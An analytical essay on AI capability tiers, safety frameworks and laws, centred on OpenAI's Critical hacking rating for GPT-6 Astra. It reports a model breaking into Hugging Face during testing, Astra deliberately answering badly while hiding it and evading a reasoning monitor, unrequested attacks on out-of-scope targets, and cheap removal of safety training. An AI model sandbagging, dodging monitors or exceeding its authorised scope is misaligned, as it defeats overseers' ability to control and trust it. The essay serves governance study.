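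Taking the highest rating suits an ordinal scale because, unlike an average, it depends only on the order of the tiers. But the rule assumes that Tier 3 for autonomy warrants the same restrictions as Tier 3 for capability. It also compounds rating errors. If each of the four axes had an independent 10 per cent chance (an invented figure) of wrongly putting a system in Tier 3, the chance of at least one such error would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent.

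Toh and Jain also define a breadth of access, X, which runs from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone may download the system anonymously). X must not exceed a limit, B. This limit cannot rise as capability, autonomy or consequences increase, and it cannot fall as demonstrated safety improves. Toh and Jain give no formula for B and describe their curves as illustrative. An authority could therefore use the mathematics to tell in which direction access should change, but would still have to decide how much access a given system should get.

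The tiers also work poorly for paired releases. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which was at the frontier when it came out. If the authority rated that model, it would presumably put both versions in Tier 3, and the public would lose access to Fable 5 even for harmless tasks such as writing letters. To avoid this, the authority would have to rate each version with its safeguards in place, and would then depend on the classifiers working, as Anthropic does.

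Toh and Jain prefer independent certification to the present system, in which developers rate their own models quickly but without outside checks. They also prefer it to thresholds written into law, which they consider slow and coarse. A public authority would have less reason than a developer to favour the developer's best customers, but it could still favour large firms if it asked for evidence that small teams can't afford to produce. Toh and Jain accept that restricting frontier systems concentrates capability among fewer users, and they rely on a broad Tier 2 and on access for vetted researchers to limit the harm.

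### Why none of this survives the release of weights

All these arrangements work only if the developer, or a company it trusts, runs the model. The identity check happens when a user signs in, the classifiers are separate programs that examine the traffic, and the logs are on the operator's computers. None of them apply to a person who downloads the weights and runs the model independently. A licence can forbid misuse, but the developer can't see who is breaking it.

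The refusals trained into a model come with its file, but further training can remove them at little cost. Toh and Jain cite an experiment by Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Other researchers have removed similar protections from a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning interface, but there the developer can detect the attempt and cut off the user.

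A test of the original model is also weak evidence about altered copies. Users can retrain the model, merge it with others or connect it to new tools, then publish the result for others to change again. Nobody has to test these versions before people use them, and the developer may not know they exist.

That loss of control has advantages for defenders. A team with its own copy can work without applying for access, keep its clients' data private and rely on the model during an emergency. Open weights also let researchers examine a model independently and make users less dependent on a few companies. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and act if necessary. The further open models lag behind the best closed ones,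 the more capability defenders would give up by relying on them.

If Wren's developer published the weights, anyone who downloaded them would immediately have the access the developer had reserved for 30 firms, without the logs or the limits on which networks they may attack. After some cheap retraining, they would also have whatever help Wren can give with the virus.

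## How thresholds and requirements are changed, and what the law adds

OpenAI changes its *Preparedness Framework* by the same procedure it uses to apply it. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on a proposed change, and the company's leadership decides, subject to the board. The leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. OpenAI commits to reviewing the framework at least once a year.

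The procedure doesn't require OpenAI to consult outsiders, give notice, or finish rating the models already in testing before it changes a threshold. OpenAI could therefore raise a threshold while a model was close to it. New evidence might justify that, but outsiders would have to see the evidence to know whether the company had raised the threshold to correct a mistake or to allow a product's release.

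For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for deploying the model. It makes no similar promise about changes to the framework, although the 2025 version came with a log of twelve changes, including the removal of the Low and Medium levels and a lower priority for safety drills. Staff can find out more than the public by asking for a summary of a model's test results and of the group's recommendation. They can also report suspected breaches of the framework.

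### When a rival takes fewer precautions

A developer can also keep its thresholds but require weaker safeguards for models that cross them. OpenAI allows itself to do this if another company develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that the risk has changed, judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's.

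The argument for such a clause is that a restriction may prevent little harm if only one developer applies it. Suppose a rival releases a model as good at hacking as Wren. As before, criminals attempt 1,000 break-ins a year, and full help with all of them would make 20 more succeed. The criminals try the rival's model first and turn to Wren if that model refuses, and the two sets of safeguards fail independently. The numbers are invented.

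| Share of attempts the rival's safeguards stop | Extra break-ins if Wren's stop 9 in 10 | Extra break-ins if Wren's stop 8 in 10 | Added by relaxing Wren's safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival model | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 in 10 | 11 | 12 | 1 |
| None | 20 | 20 | 0 |

When the rival's model helps everyone, Wren's safeguards prevent nothing and still get in the way of defenders. The middle row is harder to judge because relaxing the safeguards raises the number of break-ins from eleven to twelve, and OpenAI doesn't define how large an increase would be meaningful.

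The argument against the clause is that two developers could each cite the other to justify weakening its safeguards. If both had OpenAI's clause, one may have stronger refusals and the other faster monitoring, so each could sincerely believe it was more protective. The first might then weaken its refusals and the second its monitoring, in steps too small to look meaningful. If they measured safeguards in the same way, they couldn't both use the clause against each other, because each would have to stay more protective than the other. But every careful company could still relax its safeguards until they were only slightly better than those of the least careful one.

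OpenAI would also have to find out what safeguards the rival has. It can test another company's refusals through the public interface, but it can't see how well that company monitors its users or protects its model weights. The condition is easiest to verify when a rival publishes the weights, since few safeguards remain effective after that.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without invoking this clause. Its advisory group weighs rivals' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the four conditions don't apply to that judgment. The group could accept weaker safeguards because rivals' models already offer similar help, and OpenAI would not have to announce the change.

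Google DeepMind handles marginal risk in this less visible way. Its staff may consider other companies' public models, among other factors, but Google gives the factors no weights, so an outsider can't tell whether a rival's model changed the decision.

Anthropic made a broader concession to competition in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's clause applies only if a rival has acted carelessly, but under Anthropic's condition, as Semafor described it, even a careful rival could remove the obligation to pause if it were close enough.

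*OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September and later cited the competitive disadvantage of acting alone as a reason for common standards. The pause shows that a leading developer will sometimes accept that disadvantage, at least for a while. Common standards would weaken the case for competitor clauses if the companies most likely to trigger those clauses adopted the standards.

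### OpenAI's unfinished revision

OpenAI announced a rewrite of its own safety rules on 18 August 2026. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), it did so because it had found that its model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for hacking, and because an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing.

In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its *Preparedness Framework* before any model reached Critical, but Astra's Critical rating seems to have come first. When OpenAI announced the rating on 1 September, it linked to its April 2025 announcement for the framework it had applied. Four weeks later, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. It does not appear to have published the new framework by the end of November.

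OpenAI has changed what it requires even without a new text. Constantin describes monitoring software that examines every token (a word or part of a word) the model processes, is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost. OpenAI now requires this software for all reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol.

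The model that broke into Hugging Face had no such monitoring because OpenAI had underestimated it. A tier can't protect against this error if staff assign it too late or too low. A rule that refers to Sol is easier to apply early, because staff can compare a new model with one they already know. But someone still has to decide whether a model that is better than Sol at hacking and worse at biology counts as being at Sol's level.

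Other new requirements don't depend on a tier. OpenAI believes that developers should document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Its stated goal is a full safety case as rigorous as those in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model must pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before external release. OpenAI also considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access.

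If OpenAI writes these practices into its new framework, a model's tier may matter less during training and internal use. The company would not have to recognise that a model is Critical before taking precautions with it. However, OpenAI says the advisory group "may" review decisions about these stages, whereas under the 2025 rules it reviews every deployment the framework covers. If the new framework keeps that wording, it could widen the safeguards but make the group's review less certain.

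### What the law fixes and what it leaves to developers

The laws that apply to frontier models regulate how developers write and follow their own rules. None of the three laws below defines High or Critical or lists the safeguards a model needs at either level.

| Law | Does it set a tier? | Does it set a restriction? | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through its Code of Practice | No, but developers that sign the Code must define measurable ones | No standard one, but a signatory may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable | Assess and reduce serious risks |
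| California's SB 53 | No | No | Publish a framework, follow it and explain material changes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | No | Publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents |

The EU's Code has the strictest requirements for linking tiers to restrictions. A signatory must define measurable tiers for risks such as hacking, including at least one its model has not reached, and explain how it uses them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin for later gains in ability, weak elicitation and safeguards that fail. The first two correspond to the two parts of the safety buffer below a Google alert threshold. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory must act, for example by restricting the model or keeping it off the market.

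"Measurable" is a high standard for the thresholds in use. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the middle tier in biology as giving novices "meaningful" help. The European Commission could reasonably ask OpenAI what measurement would show that a model does this.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and order the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code is voluntary, so these powers come from the Act.

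California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities and the measures they apply, but lets them choose both. If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could relax its requirements for models rated High without breaking this law, as long as it published and explained the change. If it left its framework unchanged but didn't follow it, the state could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

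It therefore matters which document counts as the framework. When OpenAI (2026) introduced its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May, it described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. California might find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the *Preparedness Framework*. But a company that publicly claims to follow both documents could still face a complaint that it misled people.

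California sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Attorney General Rob Bonta cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control, and criticised a culture that he believes puts growth ahead of safety. These allegations concern OpenAI's conduct, not the tiers it gave its models.

New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee those developers. Incident reports could show that a tier's safeguards were too weak, but the developer would still decide how to revise them.

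### Thresholds based on computing power

The laws also set thresholds for which models and developers they cover. The EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the basic steps of computer arithmetic), and such models fall under its strictest rules for general-purpose models. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

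A common estimate for the main stage of a language model's training is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where the parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. If Wren has 100 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the total is about 9 × 10²⁴, just below the EU's line. A translation model three times the size, trained on the same amount of text, would use 2.7 × 10²⁵ and exceed it. (Both models are invented.) The presumption would cover the translator but not Wren, although Wren is much better at breaking into networks. The EU partly allows for this. The Commission can bring a smaller model under the rules, and the provider of a larger one can argue that its model doesn't belong there.

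A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, without elicitation or expert judgment. A regulator can use a compute threshold to decide which models to look at, but not which tier they belong in. OpenAI notes that its *Frontier Governance Framework* depends on legal compute thresholds, while its *Preparedness Framework* does not. The *Preparedness Framework* can therefore cover a small model that gains unexpectedly from a larger one's training, or an advanced agent that only OpenAI's staff use.

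OpenAI has since suggested a third kind of measure. According to A News, it proposed in November that developers agree on thresholds they may not pass without sufficient safeguards, starting with one based on how reliably they can monitor a model. The proposal would use perplexity, alongside other tests, to set common benchmarks. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives each a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2.

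Perplexity is measured on the finished model, so it would reflect a gain from better methods instead of more computing. But it doesn't show what the model is good at. Reinforcement learning, for example, can make a model better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. Companies would also have to use the same test passages and keep them out of their training data.

### Who checks the ratings

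Developers still rate their own models under all these laws. The EU's Code asks signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, but makes exceptions, for example when a developer can't find a suitable evaluator. California requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but doesn't require them to hire any.

Voluntary checks often give the developer some control over what the public learns. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its published account. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the four areas and seven principles OpenAI set out for outside assessors in September 2026 include time for OpenAI to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense if the finding is a working jailbreak, but it is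 harder to defend if the finding is that the company rated a model too low.

Earlier that month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised independent evaluators access like an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work with the company. It also linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which OpenAI had accepted independent assessments of its safety controls.

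| Assessor | What it examines | A limit on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview freely |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
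| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

The programme addresses alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. None of the four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI put a model in the right capability tier. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers the main purpose of embedding them.

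Critics also find the access too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. She argues that staff help evaluators find what they have overlooked. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the assessments, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not already approved.

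Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' published terms support much of the article's description. The article also reports that after the Hugging Face incident, three outside researchers had only six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers.

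The new engagements are longer. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, which would tell readers that something was missing but not what it was.

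Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a first engagement lasting six weeks. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it in early 2027 with a second assessment of about eight weeks, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions. An outside assessor would then learn more about how results lead to restrictions, but only for alignment tests, not for the capability tests that determine a model's tier.

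## How OpenAI applied its first Critical rating

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for hacking on 1 September 2026 and began releasing it two days later. No OpenAI model had reached the top tier before, so several of the company's April 2025 rules, which were still in force, applied for the first time. The strictest requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified the safeguards and security that a Critical model needs.

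| Date in 2026 | Evidence OpenAI gave for the rating | What the framework required | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Preliminary tests and expert assessments, without scores | Extra safeguards during development if it forecast that the model would reach Critical | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Nothing new | The same | Kept its largest planned training run on hold and let compliant work continue |
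| 28 August | Nothing new | The same | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Tests of exploit writing, and expert-led attacks on a browser and an operating system | A halt until it had specified Critical standards, then sufficient safeguards during development | Rated Astra Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | A system card with more detail | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Began the release, with advanced hacking help blocked for most users |

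### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI reached its first finding on the night of 6 August, after a few days of internal tests. The next day, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability. This is a weaker claim than a forecast that the model will reach Critical, but OpenAI acted as if the requirement for extra safeguards applied.

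OpenAI introduced isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and stronger encryption of the model's weights. Monitoring software had to read Astra's reasoning whenever the model worked as an agent, including during training. The company paused any Astra work that did not yet meet the new security requirements. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said teams would have to wait as long as it took to bring their work up to standard, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

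OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which announced the pause on 18 August, cited both the doubt about Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra had played no part. *Path to Astra*, posted on 1 September, linked the pause to the break-in alone. The summer's best-known pause was therefore largely a response to a model's actions, and only the restrictions of 7 August followed directly from a suspected capability tier.

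One of those restrictions gave the safety staff more power to interrupt work. If the monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also extended its monitoring requirement from training and tests to all use of Astra with tools.

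### The evidence for the rating

OpenAI's first public score for Astra was 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test built from 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives the faulty code and the fix, and must write a working exploit.

Each model gets five attempts per flaw and receives full credit if at least one succeeds completely, so a perfect score can include failed attempts. A model that succeeded in 60 per cent of independent attempts would solve about 99 per cent of the flaws and have roughly a two in three chance of a perfect score on all 41.

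Astra may also have remembered some answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published one, and used that to succeed. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. These results are stronger evidence than the perfect score because Astra could not have memorised the flaws.

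The expert-led tests came closest to the Critical threshold. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. It also found a way to turn an ordinary user's access to a well-protected operating system into full control.

These results come from OpenAI's own tests. The company also had the security firm Irregular test the model, but it did not cite Irregular's findings when it announced the rating. Nor did it say which of the two alternative Critical conditions Astra had met. The first requires exploits of all severity levels in "many" critical systems without human intervention, but the published examples cover only a few targets. OpenAI also did not say in the announcement how much the experts had helped. The rating is still reasonable, since a model that can break into a modern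 browser and a modern operating system can probably break into other things, and rating a model too high leads to more caution.

OpenAI rated Astra Critical for hacking, High for biological and chemical weapons, and below High for AI research. The two lower ratings depend more on the model having done its best, because hidden ability could mean that one of them is too low, while the hacking rating could not have been any higher. OpenAI told Astra to answer questions about dangerous subjects badly and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch Astra reliably if the model tried this on its own.

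### The halt clause

Work on Astra never stopped completely. After 7 August, OpenAI continued the training and tests that met its new requirements. On 28 August, it restarted the large reinforcement learning run, which was for future versions of Astra, and on 1 September it rated Astra Critical. On a strict reading, the halt clause did not apply on 28 August because OpenAI had not yet issued the rating. The dates do not show whether the company had already decided on it. By 1 September, when the clause clearly applied, OpenAI was holding back only some smaller experimental runs.

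Whether OpenAI complied therefore depends on whether it had specified Critical standards by then. Its posts do not show that it had published any before the work resumed. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements, such as isolating programs that run code written by a model, cutting risky work off from the internet, and testing its defences continuously. It applied the strictest version to Astra but did not publish the full requirements or call them a Critical standard. It also said its framework still had to evolve.

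On 1 September, OpenAI said that safeguards for a model like Astra must "robustly prevent" criminals from using it for serious attacks and "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions that the model takes on its own. OpenAI gave no score, cost of attack or time limit by which an outsider could judge whether it had achieved these aims. It did not mention the halt clause or explain how it had satisfied it in any of its four safety posts from 7 August to 3 September.

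The clause requires OpenAI to specify standards but not to publish them, so an internal document could have been enough. OpenAI says that new safety and security requirements were in place when it restarted the large run, which is consistent with such a document existing. The slowdown may have served the clause's purpose, because the company stopped some risky work until it had better protection. But nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that it followed the rule. The sequence shows how a developer could avoid a halt by delaying the rating until its new safeguards are ready.

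OpenAI gave more exact figures on 18 November, when it described a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If OpenAI's monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the work stops automatically. A Critical standard could include such figures, but OpenAI published this one nearly twelve weeks after restarting the large run.

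### The release and its safeguards

As with a High model, OpenAI could release Astra once it judged that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. It first released Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT users over the following days. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that, at launch, users could ask Astra to check their code for security problems, but OpenAI blocked requests to write exploits. A small group of testers got the advanced abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to defenders approved through its Daybreak programme.

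OpenAI supported the release mainly with comparisons between Astra and Sol. The first three results below are its own, and AISI measured the fourth.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful hacking requests that used jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attacked forbidden targets during a very hard hacking exercise | 56% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or blocked access at work | 64% | 19% |
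| Followed instructions about what its visible reasoning may contain | 48% | 93% |

The first result, on misuse, is that the share of these requests that got past the model's refusals fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent. Separate classifiers could still have stopped those that did. The comparison may overstate Astra's improvement because, according to the system card, OpenAI designed the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreak tests to defeat earlier models. To avoid testing Astra only on attacks it had been trained against, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking system that it had not used in training. OpenAI was still carrying out a new round of adversarial tests when it declared the safeguards sufficient on 1 September.

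The next two results concern what Astra does without a malicious user. In the second test, OpenAI placed bait (a honeypot) in the systems around some of the hardest exercises in a hacking test. A model that could not solve an exercise honestly could attack the bait instead. Sol did so in more than half of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran the test without production safeguards, so the difference came from the models.

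The fourth result weakens one of the safeguards, because OpenAI monitors Astra partly by reading its reasoning, and a model that can control what it writes there may be able to hide a plan. AISI also found that, without writing any reasoning first, Astra could solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while Sol could solve problems that take a person about 4 minutes. AISI did not test whether Astra escapes monitoring.

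OpenAI ordered Astra to attack the bait. When Astra had information that a monitor could see only its reasoning, it wrote less reasoning, and in some successful attacks it wrote none. A second monitor, which could also see Astra's actions, caught every attack. OpenAI therefore has good reason to monitor actions as well as reasoning, although Astra sometimes got past that kind of monitor too when OpenAI gave it sabotage tasks.

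OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, but treats the model's good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer. The strength of that argument depends on the evidence that Astra behaves well outside OpenAI's own tests.

### The UK test of Astra's conduct

AISI provided some of that evidence on 28 September. It had tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol. The Next Web reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

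AISI's result reflects both Astra's capability and its propensity, whereas the Critical rating covers only capability. OpenAI would have given Astra the same rating whether the model had completed unrequested attacks in none of its runs or in all of them.

Astra's higher rate of completed attacks may reflect greater skill rather than a greater inclination to exceed its instructions. To complete an attack, a model must both try and succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that both models tried in 40 per cent of runs. Sol's completion rate would be 6.3 per cent if about 16 per cent of its attempts succeeded, and Astra's would be 29.2 per cent if 73 per cent did. The whole difference would then come from skill. That would not make Astra any safer, because a more capable model does more damage when it exceeds its instructions.

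AISI's result and OpenAI's honeypot test, in which Sol behaved much worse than Astra, can both be right despite their apparent conflict, because they tested different situations. OpenAI planted two services as bait in unusually hard exercises. On 9 September it revised its system card to stress that an absence of failures there did not establish good behaviour elsewhere, and AISI found a setting in which Astra did fail. AISI's figure does not estimate how often the released model would attack something, because OpenAI runs that model with classifiers and monitoring that can stop an attack.

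### GPT-6.1 Astra

By contrast, OpenAI shelved its plan to release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on 28 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

OpenAI had praised Astra for this quality four weeks earlier, when it called Astra its most aligned model to date. Capability tiers cannot explain why the company released Astra and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Critical is the highest tier, so GPT-6.1 Astra could not have ranked above Astra even if it were much better at hacking.

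The framework allows such a decision. OpenAI can justify a release partly by claiming that the model reliably follows instructions. If tests undermine that claim, the company needs stronger evidence from other sources, such as its monitoring. Getting such evidence from monitoring would have been harder with GPT-6.1 Astra if, like Astra, it was good at controlling its visible reasoning. By November, OpenAI was offering a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

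### Prudent, too weak or harmful to defenders

OpenAI's leaders made the clearest case that the limits were prudent. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, spoke of an "incredible feeling of urgency" to prepare for similar models, both at OpenAI and elsewhere. The company accepted burdens such as research delays and the computing power that monitoring requires. These burdens make it harder to dismiss the safeguards as publicity, but they do not show that the safeguards are strong enough.

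*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected in 2025 that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for a High model. The objection applies more strongly to Astra, which OpenAI released under the same undefined standard even though it was more capable. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* argues that the real test is whether OpenAI's next framework makes the emergency safeguards permanent. Otherwise, OpenAI could relax them as quickly as it introduced them.

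The safeguards also hinder legitimate users. OpenAI expected them to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that they could interrupt defensive work and even tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but through the API the task stops.

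Long tasks are the most likely to be wrongly interrupted because each action gives the monitor another chance to make a mistake. If it wrongly stopped 1 action in 1,000 (a hypothetical rate), a 500-action task would have about a 39 per cent chance of being interrupted. A defender who has Astra search a large program overnight might find in the morning that it had stopped after an hour.

On 5 November, OpenAI offered approved defenders *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model for finding and fixing security flaws that it had trained to stay within the limits a researcher sets. But defenders with Daybreak's Blue approval still did not have access to Astra's advanced abilities, which OpenAI had said in September they would get next.

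## What tiers leave out about risk

OpenAI released Astra and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, although its scale had no rating above Astra's to give the newer model. A developer facing such a decision needs to know more than the tier, and a formula for expected harm helps to show what is missing:

expected harm = attempts × added chance of success × damage per success × share not stopped by safeguards.

With the earlier figures for Wren and an invented average loss of $2 million per break-in, the expected harm is 1,000 × 0.02 × $2 million × 0.1, or $4 million a year. Without safeguards it would be $40 million.

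*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) gives a similar formula for a developer that wants to show its safeguards are good enough. It multiplies the number of attempts by the damage from a success and by the change in the chance of success, averaged over the time different attackers are willing to spend. In this formula, safeguards slow attackers down instead of stopping a fixed share of them.

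Treating safeguards as added time is more realistic, and it makes their effect depend on how capable the model is. Suppose a novice would need 1,000 hours for an attack without a model and 400 hours with one. If getting past the safeguards takes 700 hours, the total with the model is 1,100 hours, and the novice is better off without it. A stronger model that cuts the work to 100 hours would bring the total to 800 hours, so it would be worth using even with the same safeguards.

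### What a tier measures

A capability tier mainly concerns the added chance of success, but capability can also affect other parts of the formula. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) splits attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attacks each launches. It distinguishes three ways AI can increase harm: attacks may succeed more often, attackers may launch more of them, and attackers may be able to reach larger and better defended victims.

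The simple formula counts only the rise in the success rate. Suppose a model lets criminals attempt 5,000 break-ins a year instead of 1,000, each still with a 1 in 100 chance of success. It would add 40 successful break-ins, twice as many as Wren without safeguards, but the formula would put its harm at zero. Anterola and colleagues avoid this by subtracting total harm without AI from total harm with it. OpenAI's High threshold for hacking partly covers volume because it refers to automating whole operations, but the rating doesn't record how many more attacks a model makes possible.

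Even for the added chance of success, a tier gives only a rough indication. Suppose High starts at 0.1 percentage points, its safeguards stop nine attempts in ten, and Medium requires no safeguards. For three invented models and 1,000 attempts a year, the results would be:

| Added chance of success | Tier | Extra break-ins without safeguards | Extra break-ins with the tier's safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
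| 0.09 points | Medium | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 points | High | 1 | 0.1 |
| 3 points | High | 30 | 3 |

The two models rated High differ thirtyfold but have the same safeguards. The models at 0.09 and 0.1 points are nearly identical, but the slightly weaker one does nine times as much harm after release because the safeguards don't apply to it. A developer whose model is close to the threshold therefore has a strong incentive to conclude that it falls just below.

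### Beyond the top tier

The top tier has no upper limit, so it can contain larger differences than any other. If the added chance of success doubled every four months, a developer whose model added 3 percentage points when it entered the top tier could have a model that added 24 a year later. The rating would be the same, so any rule based only on it would require nothing new.

A developer could define another tier before any model needs it. The EU's Code already asks signatories to include at least one tier their model has not reached. Another reason to do this is that people tend to avoid the extremes of a scale (Krisper, 2021, *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*). Assessors might be more willing to use Critical if it were no longer the top tier. However, the new top tier would be just as open-ended as Critical is now.

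### Averages and combinations

Comparing companies by the average tier of their models can mislead a regulator, because tiers are ranks. Stevens (1946) explains in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that ranks, strictly, allow a median but not a mean. The mean is wrong to the extent that the steps between ranks are unequal.

Averaging tier numbers can rank a company lower even when its models cause more harm. Suppose a Medium model causes 1 unit of harm, a High model 10 and a Critical model 1,000. One company has three High models, and another has one Critical and two Medium models. With the tiers numbered from 1 to 4, the first company averages 3 and the second about 2.7, although their total harms are 30 and 1,002. The median is a legitimate statistic here, but it also ranks the second company lower because it does not depend on how much harm the Critical model causes.

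Stevens didn't want to ban such averages, because they often led to useful results in practice. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to using his categories to decide which statistics are allowed. Their objection is a good reason not to treat the categories as strict rules. But an average of tiers is useful only if each step up adds about the same amount of harm, and developers have given no evidence that it does.

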